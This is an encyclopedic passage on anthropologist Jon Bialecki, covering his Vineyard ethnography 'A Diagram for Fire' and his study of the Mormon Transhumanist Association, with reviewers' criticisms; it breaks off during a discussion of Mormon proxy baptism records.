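# Jon Bialecki: from the anthropology of Christianity to Mormon transhumanism

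## Training, academic posts and field

Jon Bialecki (born 1969) is an American anthropologist of religion at the University of California, San Diego (UCSD). His first book, *A Diagram for Fire* (2017), is about the Vineyard, a family of evangelical churches that began in Southern California and whose members expect God to heal people and speak to them. His second, *Machines for Making Gods: Mormonism, Transhumanism, and Worlds without End* (2022), is about Mormons who suspect that technology is how humans are supposed to become like God.

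In *Doubt, hope, and speculation*, a talk to the Mormon Transhumanist Association (MTA), Bialecki explained his move from studying evangelicals to studying the MTA, the subject of his second book. His fieldwork among evangelicals had left him interested in what creates religious authority and where it overlaps with other kinds of authority, such as that of science. The MTA is well suited to studying these questions because its members are believers who discuss resurrection as an engineering problem. So he wrote to its board for permission to study it. He told the members that he had sympathies with both Mormonism and transhumanism but belonged to neither.

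### Degrees, posts and prizes

*Jon Bialecki*, his department's profile page at UC San Diego, lists a BA in anthropology from UCSD in 1992 and a JD, summa cum laude, in 1997 from the University of San Diego, a separate, private university. He then earned an MA (2000) and a PhD (2009) in anthropology at UCSD. He does not mention the law degree when he explains his path in his talks to the MTA or in his longer interviews, and there is no good reason to interpret his later books through his legal training.

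From 2006 to 2009, while finishing his doctorate, he was a visiting assistant professor at Reed College in Oregon, where he taught global Christianities, religious language and anthropological theory. The profile lists nothing for the next four years. He was then a lecturer in social anthropology at the University of Edinburgh from 2013 to 2015, and an honorary fellow there from 2015 to 2019. By April 2018, when Bryan Dougan interviewed him for the *American Ethnologist* website, Bialecki had moved back to the United States. He spoke of "increasing academic precarity" and called his institutional future "up in the air". He also said that he had been studying religious transhumanism for four years, so much of the fieldwork for the second book fell in a period when he held only an honorary post.

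He has taught at UCSD since 2020, according to the Mormon Transhumanist Association's *Jon Bialecki*, which gives his title as continuing lecturer. The university's own pages give it as "Lecturer", and UC San Diego's *Adjunct Professors & Lecturers* still listed him in March 2026. At the University of California, a lecturer holds a teaching appointment outside the tenure system, whereas at Edinburgh a lecturer is an ordinary junior member of the faculty. He has published more than fifty peer-reviewed articles and chapters, according to his UCSD profile.

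That profile lists one book in progress, on the anthropology of religion and artificial intelligence, and a forthcoming handbook chapter called "Virtual Religion". Shortly before the second book came out, Bialecki described three other projects in *Mormon Transhumanism*, an episode of the University of Virginia podcast Scholars & Saints: a book of anthropological theory, a study of what some Mormons call "queer polygamy", and a social history of Kolob, the star that Mormon scripture places nearest to God's throne. The profile also lists a 2022 article on Kolob.

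Profiles of Bialecki also disagree on small details. UCSD calls the second book "A Machine for Making Gods". This is probably a leftover working title, since Syndicate's *Jon Bialecki* also used it in an author note written while he was finishing the manuscript. UCSD credits *A Diagram for Fire* with the 2017 Sharon Stephens Prize without mentioning that the prize was shared. The American Ethnological Society, which awards it, lists the book as joint winner, and Minnesota State University Moorhead's *Sharon Stephens Prize* names the other winner as Nayanika Mathur's *Paper Tiger*. In 2018 the book also placed in the Society for the Anthropology of Religion's Clifford Geertz Prize. Its publisher, University of California Press, says it took third place, while Human Stories' *Jon Bialecki* says it received an honorable mention.

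Bialecki also writes for people who don't read anthropology journals. On *Platypus*, a blog about the anthropology of science and technology, he published a post on Mormon transhumanists and AI and introduced a series on transhumanism with Ian Lowrie. He wrote for the Political Theology Network about the February 2023 revival at Asbury, a Christian university in Kentucky, and what it might mean for Christian nationalism. He also has an author page on The Immanent Frame, a forum on religion and secularism.

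### Joining in as a method

Both books are based on participant observation, the standard method of anthropology since the early twentieth century. The researcher spends a long time with a group, takes part in its activities, and records what its members say and do.

Bialecki had to explain this to the MTA, which he was about to study. He used the example of a blog essay that had drawn on the film *Ex Machina* to criticise transhumanism, including the association, as patriarchal. The essay was based on texts, but Bialecki had been talking to people. He could report that several women sat on the association's board and that a good number of members sympathised with the campaign to ordain women in the Mormon church. He could also report that women were underrepresented and that members disagreed about all of this. He argued that critics who work from texts are tempted to make claims about the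 essence of a movement, and that such claims are harder to maintain after spending time with its members.

According to Bialecki, taking part gives a researcher two kinds of knowledge. Some of it can be written down, like the rules of a game. The rest is tacit and comes only from doing the activity. In the Vineyard, this included prayer and healing. Bialecki defended to Dougan the use of the researcher's own body as "an incredible recording surface", but granted that it is irrelevant to many research questions.

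The method is harder to use with suburban Americans, who have jobs and can always say they are busy, than with villagers, who can't easily avoid an anthropologist living next door. Mormons are harder still to study, Bialecki told Scholars & Saints, because so much of what matters to them happens in the family, which is hard for an outsider to enter, and in the temple, where a non-Mormon can't take part or watch. The MTA is easier to get into but difficult to locate, because it is spread across online forums, conferences and podcasts, as well as the homes and congregations where members talk to people who have never heard of transhumanism.

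The members Bialecki studied also respond to his work. He joked to them that whatever he got right they would already know, and whatever was new to them would be wrong.

### Why anthropologists avoided Christians

Bialecki made his name in the anthropology of Christianity, the comparative study of Christian groups by anthropologists. Bialecki, Haynes and Robbins (2008) surveyed the field in *The Anthropology of Christianity* when it was, by their reckoning, about a decade old. Naomi Haynes and Joel Robbins were both at UCSD, and Bialecki was at Reed with his UCSD doctorate nearly done. All three were helping to build the field they described, and their survey is still the best short introduction to it.

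Bialecki and colleagues think familiarity is too simple an explanation for why anthropology, a discipline devoted to human variety, neglected the world's largest religion. On that explanation, anthropologists went looking for difference, and for most Americans and Europeans Christianity was what they had left at home. Bialecki and colleagues borrow a better explanation from Robbins's earlier work, in which Christians seem to secular anthropologists both too similar and too different. Anthropologists expected them to be familiar, but they voted for parties the anthropologists opposed and cared more about private devotion than public struggle. The survey repeats the phrase "disappointing subalterns" for such people in the Global South, who were poor and marginal but not rebellious in the way a sympathetic visitor had hoped.

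A third, deeper reason is that anthropologists habitually looked for long continuities beneath recent change. If a village had converted thirty years ago, its Christianity seemed to them a superficial layer over the real culture, and not worth two years of study.

Christianity then became impossible for anthropologists to ignore. It spread enormously in sub-Saharan Africa, Asia and Oceania over the twentieth century, especially in the second half, and Protestantism boomed in Latin America. On the podcast, Bialecki gives the example of a fieldworker who has set aside two years to study local ritual in the highlands of Papua New Guinea, and arrives to find everyone discussing the Rapture, when some Christians expect God to take believers up to heaven. In the United States, the evangelical right had become a political force that scholars had to understand. The survey also describes a change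 within anthropology. From the late 1970s, anthropologists had got used to questioning their own habits, which made it easy to question their silence about Christians.

Hann (2008), in *The Anthropology of Christianity per se*, called the complaints of long neglect exaggerated. He has a point, since the survey itself lists studies of conversion and missions going back decades. But those studies mostly lacked comparison across regions, with anthropologists of Melanesia and of Brazil reading one another because both worked on Christians. The late date holds up reasonably well as the start of that comparison. Robbins (2014), in *The Anthropology of Christianity*, called the history contested and said there was intellectual value in treating the field as largely a product of the new century. Bialecki (2018), in the encyclopedia entry *Christianity*, described a hostility that had extended to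 Christian anthropologists as well as to the study of Christians.

### What the new field argued about

The liveliest early dispute was over whether anthropologists should believe the many converts who say they have made a complete break with their past. Michael Scott urged caution. He argued that people meet Christianity in pieces, such as a hymn or a bit of catechism, and make sense of these with ideas they already have, so the result is continuous with the old culture whatever the converts say.

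Bialecki and colleagues found this reasonable but raised several objections. Conversion can change how people speak and what sort of person they take themselves to be, as well as what they believe. A homemade theology can still lead its makers to talk with Christians elsewhere, who may then bring it closer to what other Christians believe. Taken far enough, the argument also implies that nobody ever learns anything new. And if every local Christianity is only local culture, there is nothing left to compare. This last objection mattered most for Bialecki, whose first book is largely an attempt to say how groups that differ so much can still have something in common.

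The other big theme was individualism, the idea that Christianity, and Protestantism above all, separates people from their kin and puts them alone before God. The survey has good cases on both sides. In Malawi, young Pentecostals claimed the power of the Holy Spirit and so bypassed elders whose authority rested on age. In parts of Africa, breaking with the past meant breaking with relatives who expected money. But in Latin America, conversion often sent men back to their families, with the wages they had been spending on drink and gambling. Preachers of the prosperity gospel, who promise that God will repay donations with wealth, seem to promote capitalism, yet studies of such believers in Sweden found something closer to gift exchange, with words and goods tying people together.

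Bialecki and colleagues tried to reconcile the cases by asking how long Christianity had been in a place. They suggested that it loosens old ties and looks modern where it is new, while believers in places where it is old, such as the United States, stress their dependence on God and use that to challenge the idea of the self-made individual. They offered this as an untested way of harmonising the literature.

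They were franker about the field's uneven coverage, writing that Pentecostals had received "perhaps inordinate" attention while Orthodox Christians and non-charismatic Catholics had received very little. Chris Hann also saw a problem in the analysis, which he found too concerned with ideas and too Protestant in its assumptions.

Bialecki's Vineyard study is about charismatic Christianity, a heavily studied subject in the anthropology of Christianity. Charismatic Christians expect gifts of the Holy Spirit: healing, prophecy, speaking in tongues (prayer in sounds that belong to no language the speaker knows) and the casting out of demons. Pentecostal churches made these practices central in the early twentieth century, and charismatics took them up elsewhere, including in Catholic parishes and evangelical congregations. Once anthropologists got over their reluctance, they had a professional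 reason to like charismatics, because a church that casts out demons is much closer to what they had trained to study than a church without such practices.

### Mormons and transhumanists

Anthropologists' reluctance to study Christians faded, but this did little for the study of Mormons. Bialecki told Scholars & Saints that many anthropologists carry a "Protestant unconscious", an unexamined sense of what proper religion looks like, which Mormonism violates. Talal Asad had similarly argued that anthropologists' usual definition of religion, as a matter of inner belief, generalised the Christianity of the modern West. That argument is prominent in the 2008 survey.

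Bialecki admitted that he had assumed Mormons were all alike, a "monoculture", and acknowledged that a scholar of American Christianity should have known better. He changed his mind after meeting a very unusual kind of Mormon. He also thought that scholars raised in the church, despite their advantages, tended to pursue questions that mattered to Mormons and so lost the interest of other readers.

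Transhumanism, the other half of the second book, is the expectation and promotion of technologies that would take humans beyond the limits of their species. These usually include genetic engineering, nanotechnology, artificial intelligence and cronics, the freezing of the dead in the hope of reviving them. In 2018 Bialecki told Dougan that transhumanists anticipate changes so deep that "we in effect would no longer be human". Bialecki (2025), in *The Mormon Archive's First Ten Thousand Years*, writes of both anticipating and advocating technologies, and of transcending the limits that have historically defined the species. The later wording is better because it makes clear that transhumanists want these changes and do not merely predict them, and it leaves open whether the resulting beings would still be human.

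Bialecki trained in the American tradition of Franz Boas, who combined archaeology, linguistics, physical anthropology and the study of culture into one science of the human, partly to fight the racial theories of his day. In *After Anthropos*, a later talk to the Mormon Transhumanist Association (MTA), Bialecki asked what such a science would do if humans changed into something else.

Transhumanists are mostly white and male, with plenty of exceptions, and most are atheists. Many regard religion as a dishonest competitor that offers a fake immortality while they work on a real one. They call religious people "deathists".

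## The Vineyard study and the idea of the diagram

Before he turned to transhumanists, Bialecki tried to describe the Vineyard, and people kept correcting him. If he said that its churches leaned towards progressive politics, someone would name a reactionary congregation, and if he called its worship ecstatic, someone would call it meditative. Colleagues who studied other charismatic and Pentecostal groups told him that whatever he thought distinctive about the Vineyard also happened at their field sites. He told Anna Eisenstein in *Jon Bialecki on his book, A Diagram for Fire* that each Vineyard was unique and yet all charismatic Christianity was the same.

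Bialecki tries to solve this puzzle in *A Diagram for Fire*. The fire in the title is the Holy Spirit, and the diagram is a set of relations that can appear in very different settings.

### Fieldwork and a first attempt

The book grew out of Bialecki's 2009 dissertation, *The kingdom and its subjects*, for which he did fieldwork in Southern California churches and small prayer meetings. The churches met in places like converted warehouses and school auditoriums, as he mentions in *The Judgment of God and the Non-elephantine Zoo*. The small groups met in homes, where members taught one another to hear from God. Bialecki joined in where he could and recorded how people prayed, talked, handled money and argued about politics. Many of the people he studied were highly educated and knew what a dissertation was. When he asked one Bible study group to choose pseudonyms, each member picked the real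 name of someone else in the group.

In *Does God Exist in Methodological Atheism?* (2014), Bialecki called himself "in effect an atheist", but argued that anthropologists should still describe God as a social actor in groups like the Vineyard. He thought that leaving God out meant missing much of how believers deal with the world.

In the dissertation he explained the Vineyard through two kinds of Christianity that its founders had tried to combine: evangelicalism, in which believers submit to a God outside them, and Pentecostalism, in which they take part in a God present within them. Bialecki argued that the two never merged, and that the tension between them explained much of what Vineyard believers did. His early articles also used paired opposites. He contrasted stewardship, the careful management of what God provides, with sacrifice in his work on money, and speech that pulls towards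 a centre with speech that moves away from it in his work on language. He could then place any church or believer somewhere between the two poles of a pair.

The model worked tolerably well as description, but Bialecki came to find it "procrustean" and "a bit of a claustrophobic model". A church could move towards stewardship or towards sacrifice, even suddenly, but only to positions already on the line between them. This left no room for novelty, even though the people he was studying want God to surprise them.

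### Christianity as something virtual

Many anthropologists would have treated each church as its own case. Bialecki calls this habit nominalism, the view that a word such as "Christianity" is only a label for separate cases with nothing real in common. In *Virtual Christianity*, a 2010 post for The Immanent Frame, he traced the habit to the 1980s, when anthropologists became suspicious of large objects of study such as cultures and societies and began to narrow their cases to events, moments and individuals. He granted that they had some reason to, since Christians differ even in how they treat the Bible. Some Seventh-day Adventists in Madagascar study it late into the evening by candlelight, while members of the Friday Masowe church in Zimbabwe reject it as a physical object and sometimes liken it to toilet paper.

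Bialecki wanted to describe what such groups share without pretending that they are alike. He turned to the French philosopher Gilles Deleuze (1925–1995) and his idea of the virtual. In the encyclopedia entry *Deleuze* (2018), Bialecki explains the virtual as a real, open set of potentials whose results can look quite different from place to place. He contrasts it with the possible, which is already complete and lacks only existence. He uses a stock example from topology, the branch of mathematics that ignores size and stretching. A doughnut and a coffee cup are both versions of a torus, because either could be stretched into the other without tearing, and neither is a more proper torus than the other.

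Deleuze also described the virtual as a problem and actual things as its solutions, which is a more useful version for a fieldworker. For the Adventists and the Masowe, the problem might be how to be in touch with a God who isn't visibly there. The Adventists use a text to do this, while the Masowe reject texts because they see them as an obstacle.

Bialecki (2012), in *Virtual Christianity in an age of nominalist anthropology*, developed this into a criticism of his own field. He blamed nominalism for the way anthropologists of Christianity kept declining to define what they were studying, and for their use of another of Deleuze's terms, the "assemblage", without the virtual. Smith (2019), in *Transcendental Academia*, a sympathetic account of Bialecki's method, discusses one of his examples, Jarrett Zigon's study of a heroin rehabilitation clinic near St Petersburg sponsored by the Russian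 Orthodox Church. Zigon found neoliberalism, Soviet ideas about making a "new man" and secular therapy at work there alongside Orthodoxy, and gave neoliberalism the leading role. Bialecki objected that this treated Christianity as an unstable jumble with no power of its own to influence the clinic's direction.

In 2010 Bialecki himself raised the obvious objection to the virtual, that if everything actual has a virtual side, the idea might become "a tool used to account for everything, and hence, nothing". He replied that studying Christians through the problems they face had already produced some of the best books in the field. But he admitted that the anthropologists who wrote those books had not used Deleuze, so the books are weak evidence that anyone needs him. Bialecki's better argument is that the virtual gives anthropologists a way to discuss features that barely appear in one church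 and dominate another.

### Prisons, cats and churches

The diagram is a narrower version of the same idea. In *Discipline and Punish*, Michel Foucault described a model prison in which guards can see the inmates, but the inmates can't tell when they are being watched. Deleuze read Foucault as saying that the same relations appear in schools, factories, hospitals and military units. He called such a set of relations a diagram. A diagram can organise very different people and materials, and a school that shares one with a prison is not an imperfect copy of the prison.

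Bialecki arrived at this idea partly through biology. He had been reading about how embryos develop and how biologists classify species, and he noticed that the same abstract relations between body parts can take different physical forms. He told Eisenstein that there are many kinds of cat, all recognisable as members of the cat family, but none is the ideal cat. One species may be statistically typical, but the others aren't developing towards it. He wanted to treat charismatic churches the same way, so that an unusual Vineyard church would no longer be an exception to a rule.

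In *After the Denominozoic*, Bialecki (2014) applied evolutionary thinking to the history of churches. Sociologists had usually described denominations as going through a cycle in which a strict sect breaks away, grows into a comfortable church, and then provokes a new breakaway. Bialecki instead described them as branches that each develop a different answer to a shared problem. On this view, when a church splits, both halves are equally old. Churches also borrow practices from one another, much as bacteria exchange genes.

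The Vineyard began in 1973 as a group of Christian musicians in a Los Angeles living room. The pastor who gathered them came from Calvary Chapel, an Orange County church of the hippie "Jesus People" movement. The Vineyard allowed charismatic practices in its main meetings, whereas Calvary Chapel kept them to separate gatherings after the service. In 1982 John Wimber, a specialist in church growth, brought his own Calvary Chapel congregation and nearly thirty others into the Vineyard, and soon became its leader. In 1994 a Vineyard church in Toronto went much further, with a revival at which people laughed uncontrollably, behaved as if drunk and imitated animals. The Vineyard eventually asked the Toronto church to leave.

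This history fits Bialecki's picture of branches, but it also fits the simpler explanation that charismatic churches resemble one another because they have common ancestors and copy each other. Wimber's Vineyard ran conferences that taught people how to heal and prophesy, and many outsiders attended. The diagram is useful only if it explains something that copying doesn't. The best candidate is the miracle, because believers recognise the same kind of event in things that look nothing alike.

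### How a miracle works

Bialecki told Eisenstein that Vineyard believers reckon with divine, human and demonic will. God's will is strong in both power and feeling but often hard to read, and believers call God "messy". Human will is weak because people want conflicting things, including things they think they shouldn't want. A miracle is a sign that shows people what God wants and gives them the chance to want it too. People still have to accept it, which is partly why believers speak of healing and prophecy as gifts. In *Character as gift and erasure* (2018), Bialecki adds that these gifts are more about submitting to God than gaining a personal trait.

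Timothy Carroll explains in a long review of *A Diagram for Fire* that the diagram of this event has four elements: the sign, something willing, something unwilling, and a ground, or border, around them. The willing and unwilling elements can be two impulses in one person, different people, or factions in a church. Bialecki gave Dougan a simpler test, in which an event is a miracle for those who see in it a divine sign that breaks with the expected order and demands a response.

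In *Playing with Fire*, part of a symposium on the book, Webb Keane asked why religious people should look for surprise rather than moral order or the comfort of a community. Bialecki replied that Vineyard believers can already find both. They watch for surprise as a signal because an event that nobody planned is less likely to be their own doing.

Bialecki uses "miracle" broadly. It can cover finding money on the street in the exact amount of an urgent bill, or a change of heart that seems psychologically impossible. Timothy Larsen, a historian who has worshipped in Vineyard churches, objected in the same symposium that members prefer the phrase "signs and wonders", because it doesn't rule out a natural explanation. Bialecki said he had wanted a word that would work for comparing different groups. This is reasonable, but it means the book's central category is Bialecki's own and only partly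 that of Vineyard members.

The book's cases vary widely. In one, a young man in the Midwest saw the word LIAR across the face of a candidate for senior pastor of his church, an experience that eventually led him to the Vineyard. Hillary Kaell pointed out in the symposium that only the form of the message was strange, since judging a future pastor's sincerity is ordinary church business.

Healing involves at least two people and works on a body. Believers may speak of the disease itself as a demonic thing that resists God, and the patient has to be open to being healed. Prophecy works through words and is a learned practice. In the home groups, members share an "impression" or a vision modestly enough that the others can reject it. A travelling prophet who visited one group was much less restrained. The prophet moved around the room, right about some people and wrong about others, and set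 off violent physical reactions. Carroll thinks this scene is the best ethnography in the book.

In another case, an injured dancer told her small group that she needed both healing and money. The group prayed about the injury but not about her debt, and members quietly raised the money. Bialecki counts the gift as a miracle because it went against the self-interest of ordinary economic life. Believers took it as a "move of God", even though everyone could see where the money came from.

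In Bialecki's reading, an unexpected sign of God's will meets resistance in each of these cases, and someone has to respond. The cases differ in their material, which may be a word, a body or a sum of money, in their intensity, and in the number of people involved.

Larsen had a simpler explanation for the gift to the dancer. He argued that the members would have been ashamed to pray for something they could pay for, because according to the Letter of James it does no good to wish a needy person well and do nothing about their physical needs. Bialecki pointed out that nobody had mentioned the passage. Larsen answered that this was to be expected, since mentioning it would have invited freeloaders.

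This disagreement matters because Bialecki has a second diagram, which he calls "actuarial". In it, believers dutifully follow old signs from God, such as scripture, tradition or moral rules, instead of watching for new ones. If Larsen is right, the gift seems to fit the actuarial diagram better than the charismatic one.

### When the sign fails, and when it divides people

Vineyard believers often doubt that an event came from God. They joke that a prophecy might come from "last night's undigested pizza". In one example from *A Diagram for Fire*, a prophet praying for someone pushes them when he should have waited for them to fall. Bialecki describes such cases as the diagram collapsing: something that should have been a sign from God turns out to have an ordinary cause, or at least a plausible one. Anna Strhan (2017), reviewing the book, connects this to the secular world that believers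 share with people of other religions and none. Accepting that an event may not have been a miracle allows them to live without certainty about what God is doing.

Unanswered prayers don't have to end belief. The Vineyard teaches that God's kingdom has arrived but is not yet complete, so believers expect some prayers to fail. Bialecki also met people who had gone off on their own, without a charismatic church, and saw signs everywhere. The signs matched their hopes and fears too closely, and these people needed other believers to tell them when they were wrong.

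Bialecki is more worried about conflicts of wills that involve a whole church or nation. Believers may conclude that everyone's will is mixed and that everyone must change, but they may also decide that their own side wants what God wants and that their opponents don't. Charismatics can also describe a bad tendency as a demon, which makes this worse. Someone in the Vineyard might pray to cast out "the spirit of depression", and members mostly switch between this language and that of popular psychology without harm. But applying it to a group of people turns opponents into agents of the demonic. Bialecki called this "an obvious and continuous danger" when he spoke to Eisenstein, and said that related charismatic movements had fallen into it more than once in the previous three decades.

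Bialecki also sees the charismatic diagram in electoral politics. He told Dougan that Donald Trump was such an unlikely candidate in 2016 that many evangelicals could only take his victory as a sign from God. He offered this as one reason among several for Trump's appeal, and said that left-wing evangelicals look for startling signs too. This may well describe how some voters understood the result, but it explains their votes less well, since white evangelicals had backed much more conventional Republicans by similar margins.

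### Religion in general

In the book's conclusion, Bialecki extends the argument to religion as a whole. He defines religion as any way of relating to beings that are "strikingly more than human". This revises the Victorian anthropologist E. B. Tylor's definition of religion as belief in spiritual beings. Bialecki drops "spiritual" because not everyone divides the world into spirit and matter, and "belief" because using it as the criterion favours Protestants.

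Bialecki doesn't think religion has a purpose of its own. People who ask the gods for a good harvest may care about the crops and have no interest in the supernatural. Religion can slow change by tying it to demanding rituals or speed it up by introducing something disruptive, and he suspects that most religions do both. Carroll said this sounded equally true of law. Bialecki more or less agreed and said that states and nations pose a similar problem of making something absent present.

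Carroll disagreed strongly on only one point, the role of materials. Bialecki had argued that religion is less tied to particular materials than art is, and so has more room to vary. Carroll answered that Christians have condemned one another as heretics for changing the bread and wine of the Eucharist. Bialecki replied that people who fight over the right bread must recognise the alternatives as attempts at the same thing. This reply defends the diagram well, but it doesn't show that religion is freer than art, and Bialecki conceded that others could reasonably disagree.

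Kaell had a more basic objection to the definition. It is based on what anthropologists call the "problem of presence", the difficulty of dealing with a god who seems to be absent. Kaell thought this problem was very Christian, since Christians believe that God was once on earth, has left and will return. She doubted that the definition would persuade scholars of Hinduism, Buddhism or ancestor cults. This is a serious problem because the definition was meant to escape Protestant assumptions.

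### What would count against a diagram?

The reviewers mostly admired the book. Strhan thought it improved on studies that explain charismatic Christianity mainly by economic forces, because it shows how a religious movement changes and how its parts connect. Carroll had never visited a Vineyard church, but he recognised everything in Bialecki's descriptions from his own evangelical upbringing. This lends some support to the idea of a wider pattern, but it made him wonder what was special about the Vineyard. Bialecki answered that the Vineyard is "particular", one recognisable version of something many churches share, and neither exceptional nor representative.

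In her Reading Religion review of *A Diagram for Fire*, Leanne Williams Green worried that the theory was too abstract for other researchers to apply elsewhere. She also thought some readers would ask whether the claims about the Vineyard could stand without it. Many of them can. Readers don't need Deleuze to see that these believers treat surprise as evidence of God, or that they learn to filter out false signs. But Williams Green also saw that the abstraction lets Bialecki compare the Vineyard with religions that look nothing like it.

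Girish Daswani applied the diagram to Pentecostals in Ghana. He described Albert, the founder of a charismatic church, whose visions had convinced him that he had lived before, once as an African prince murdered by his fiancée. Albert felt the Holy Spirit in these visions, but he had told only his wife, because other Christians would call reincarnation the devil's work. Daswani took this as a case that did not fit. Bialecki replied that the visions came from the same underlying process but led to a belief Albert's church could not accept, and that religion always has such cracks.

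The reply may be right about Albert, but it also makes the theory hard to refute. Keane and Daswani both come close to asking what a fieldworker could observe that would count against a diagram. Bialecki's two conditions for a miracle suggest one answer. If members of a charismatic church regularly accepted events as miracles even though they had fully expected them, or even though the events required nothing of anyone, that should count against the charismatic diagram. But Bialecki could assign the expected events to the actuarial diagram and treat the rest as cracks or collapses. A real test would require him to say in advance when each diagram should appear, so that a case like the gift to the dancer could turn out to fit the wrong diagram.

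## The turn to Mormon transhumanists

Bialecki began studying the MTA about two years before *A Diagram for Fire* came out. He later told the members that he had first heard of them through anthropology. He approached the association's board in about April 2015.

The reason he gave the members for studying them was an interest in religious authority that came from his work on the Vineyard, not his old belief that Mormons were a "monoculture". He told Scholars & Saints that he hadn't gone looking for a case to fit a theory. He said that anthropologists are "hostage" to the people they work with and that the material forces them to theorise.

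The two projects have more in common than this account suggests. Bialecki had treated Vineyard churches as variants with no ideal version behind them, and he described secular and Mormon transhumanism to the podcast in the same way, reusing the example of the doughnut and the coffee cup. In *Coda*, an essay on anthropologists' own identities, he recalls that the anthropology of Christianity formed around Fenella Cannell's question, "what difference does Christianity make?" He asks a similar question in his 2025 article on the MTA, about what difference religion makes to transhumanism. Bialecki doesn't offer these continuities as reasons for the move, and they may only mean that he applied the same approach to a new subject.

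### The association

Fourteen people founded the MTA in 2006. Most were graduates of Brigham Young University (BYU), the church's university, and lived around Provo, Utah. According to Bialecki, they had degrees in subjects such as philosophy, music and linguistics but had ended up in Utah's booming technology industry, and they met in internet chat rooms to work out what that industry meant. They began to suspect that God intended people to use engineering to fulfil some of the promises of Joseph Smith, the founder of Mormonism.

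They set up a nonprofit independent of the church and applied to affiliate with Humanity+, the largest secular transhumanist organisation. Humanity+ accepted them but later removed them, allegedly because they were religious. It took them back after its leadership changed.

The MTA took part in conferences on Mormonism and engineering in 2009 and on transhumanism and spirituality in 2010, then began holding its own every year, according to The Good Men Project's *If you're a Mormon, you should be a transhumanist*. By 2020 it had more than a thousand members and was the oldest and largest religious transhumanist group. Some members are devout, some have left the church, and some have no other connection to Mormonism. According to Bialecki's *Machines for Making Gods* (2022), the MTA's ideas about God and technology also help protect people in Mormon parts of the American West from some of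 the social pressure that comes with losing their faith. Bialecki told the members that Mormons always saw them as transhumanists, while transhumanists always saw them as Mormons.

### Gods made of matter

Mormonism combines with transhumanism more easily than most kinds of Christianity would. Mormons believe in theosis, also called exaltation, the process by which humans become gods or godlike. Transhumanists who expect people to outgrow their species hope for something similar.

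Mormons also believe that everything is matter. They hold that spirit is a finer kind of matter, and that God has a body and so must live in a physical place, near Kolob. In this view, there is no separate supernatural world beyond the reach of engineers.

Bialecki tentatively attributes the Mormon view of miracles to Brigham Young, who led the church after Smith. On this view, God works within the laws of nature, using them in ways that humans have not discovered. This is very different from the Vineyard, where believers look for God in events that nobody planned. If miracles are technical work, people can in principle learn to do them, and MTA members see no reason to wait. Some compare technology to ordinances, rituals such as baptism that God leaves to humans to perform.

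Many members accept the simulation hypothesis, the idea that our universe may be a computation run by other beings. It lets them believe in a creator who needs no supernatural powers and imagine how they might create worlds of their own after becoming gods. Some also take it to suggest that simulated people would have the same moral standing as their makers.

These doctrines permit Mormon transhumanism but don't make it inevitable. Bialecki pointed out to the MTA that other Mormons talk about blood moons and the end of the world, so Mormon thought alone can't explain why MTA members are interested in how today's technology might develop into something cosmic.

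### The argument of *Machines for Making Gods*

Bialecki wanted to explain how Mormonism and transhumanism could be so similar when most Mormons and transhumanists consider them incompatible. He turned to structuralism, which most anthropologists now regard as out of date. Structuralists hold that things get their meaning from contrasts with other things. People can understand an unfamiliar accent, for example, because the speaker still distinguishes "p" from "b", even if neither sounds quite right. The French anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss thought that kinship and myth worked in a similar way, and that this reflected a mental apparatus all humans share.

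Over his four volumes on the myths of the Americas, Lévi-Strauss relied less and less on this shared apparatus. He became more interested in how a myth changes when it crosses a border, as some parts expand, others shrink and others are inverted. Bialecki draws on the Brazilian anthropologist Eduardo Viveiros de Castro's reading of these volumes, and calls the approach "structuralism without structures". There are only versions that people can transform into one another, with no hidden original behind them. Mormonism, secular transhumanism and Mormon transhumanism are versions in this sense, and none is a corruption of the others.

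Bialecki also describes each movement as a "possibility space", a range of thoughts open to its members. Where two spaces overlap, people start asking questions that neither movement asks, and the answers open a new space. His example is "queer polygamy". Some MTA members who care about LGBTQ issues have reimagined early Mormon polygamy as sacred bonds, of friendship or something like marriage, that don't depend on gender or male authority. Blaire Ostler, a former chief executive of the MTA, is one of the idea's main proponents.

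Bialecki calls this kind of thinking speculation, by which he means exploring possibilities without being limited to what now exists or to official doctrine. Anthropologists usually explain religion either by belief or by discipline, meaning the training of bodies and habits. Bialecki thinks each produces the other. People submit to discipline because they believe it will change them, and they believe because their upbringing has disciplined them. In the Mormon church, belief and discipline together protected the community from a hostile country and kept it from breaking apart.

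Speculation is dangerous to a church like this. Around the 1870s, some Mormons took up spiritualism, the practice of contacting the dead, and challenged Young's authority, so the church had to discipline them. But the church also needed speculation, because Smith had described a universe with many gods without explaining much about how it worked. Its leaders could have settled each question by revelation, but revelation would carry less authority if they used it for everything.

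Bialecki connects speculation to the French philosopher Henri Bergson's distinction between closed societies, where morality means looking after one's own people, and open societies, which welcome everyone. Bergson thought every real group had elements of both. The Mormon church has shut down debates about race, gender and sexuality, but it offers salvation to everyone and has more members outside the United States than inside. Transhumanists promise an end to scarcity for all, but many are hostile to religious people, including MTA members. Speculation matters here because people have to imagine a more open society before they can build one.

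Bialecki also argues that because speculation is only thought, it can go in almost any direction, whatever conditions it starts from. He expected some anthropologists to disagree strongly. They would have a good case, since Mormon transhumanists speculate about raising the dead in a very Mormon way.

### Who raises the dead?

Some secular transhumanists expect an "omega point" at the end of time, when immensely intelligent beings will bring everyone back to life by simulating whole worlds. People living now can only wait for it.

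Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and probably the best-known transhumanist, is already working to revive his father, a composer whom he lost early in life. He has collected his father's writings, music and photographs to build an artificial intelligence that would in effect be his father. The project is limited to this one man, and Kurzweil has expressed ambivalence about bringing back even his mother.

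Mormon transhumanists agree with Kurzweil that humans should do the work, but they want to do it together and for all the dead. Bialecki treats the three plans as variations on a single idea that differ in who acts and who benefits. His scheme also allows a fourth plan, in which others later revive a single person. Cryonics fits this plan well, since the customer pays to be frozen and then depends on future engineers.

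The scheme sorts the plans, but it doesn't explain why Mormons in particular would want to revive everyone. Bialecki gives a historical explanation in *The Mormon Archive's First Ten Thousand Years*.

### Records that save

Mormons believe that people need certain ordinances to reach the highest heaven, and that only someone with a body can receive them. A living Mormon is therefore baptised on behalf of a dead person, who can refuse the baptism. Smith announced this practice, proxy baptism, in 1840. Many Mormons had recently died in violence in Missouri or of malaria in Illinois, and Smith's older brother Alvin had died before he could be baptised as a Mormon.

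At first people went to the river and were baptized on behalf of dead relatives and friends. Smith then required an eyewitness to record each baptism, and taught that what was recorded on earth would be recorded in heaven. For Smith, the record was part of what made a baptism valid, not just a description of it afterward.

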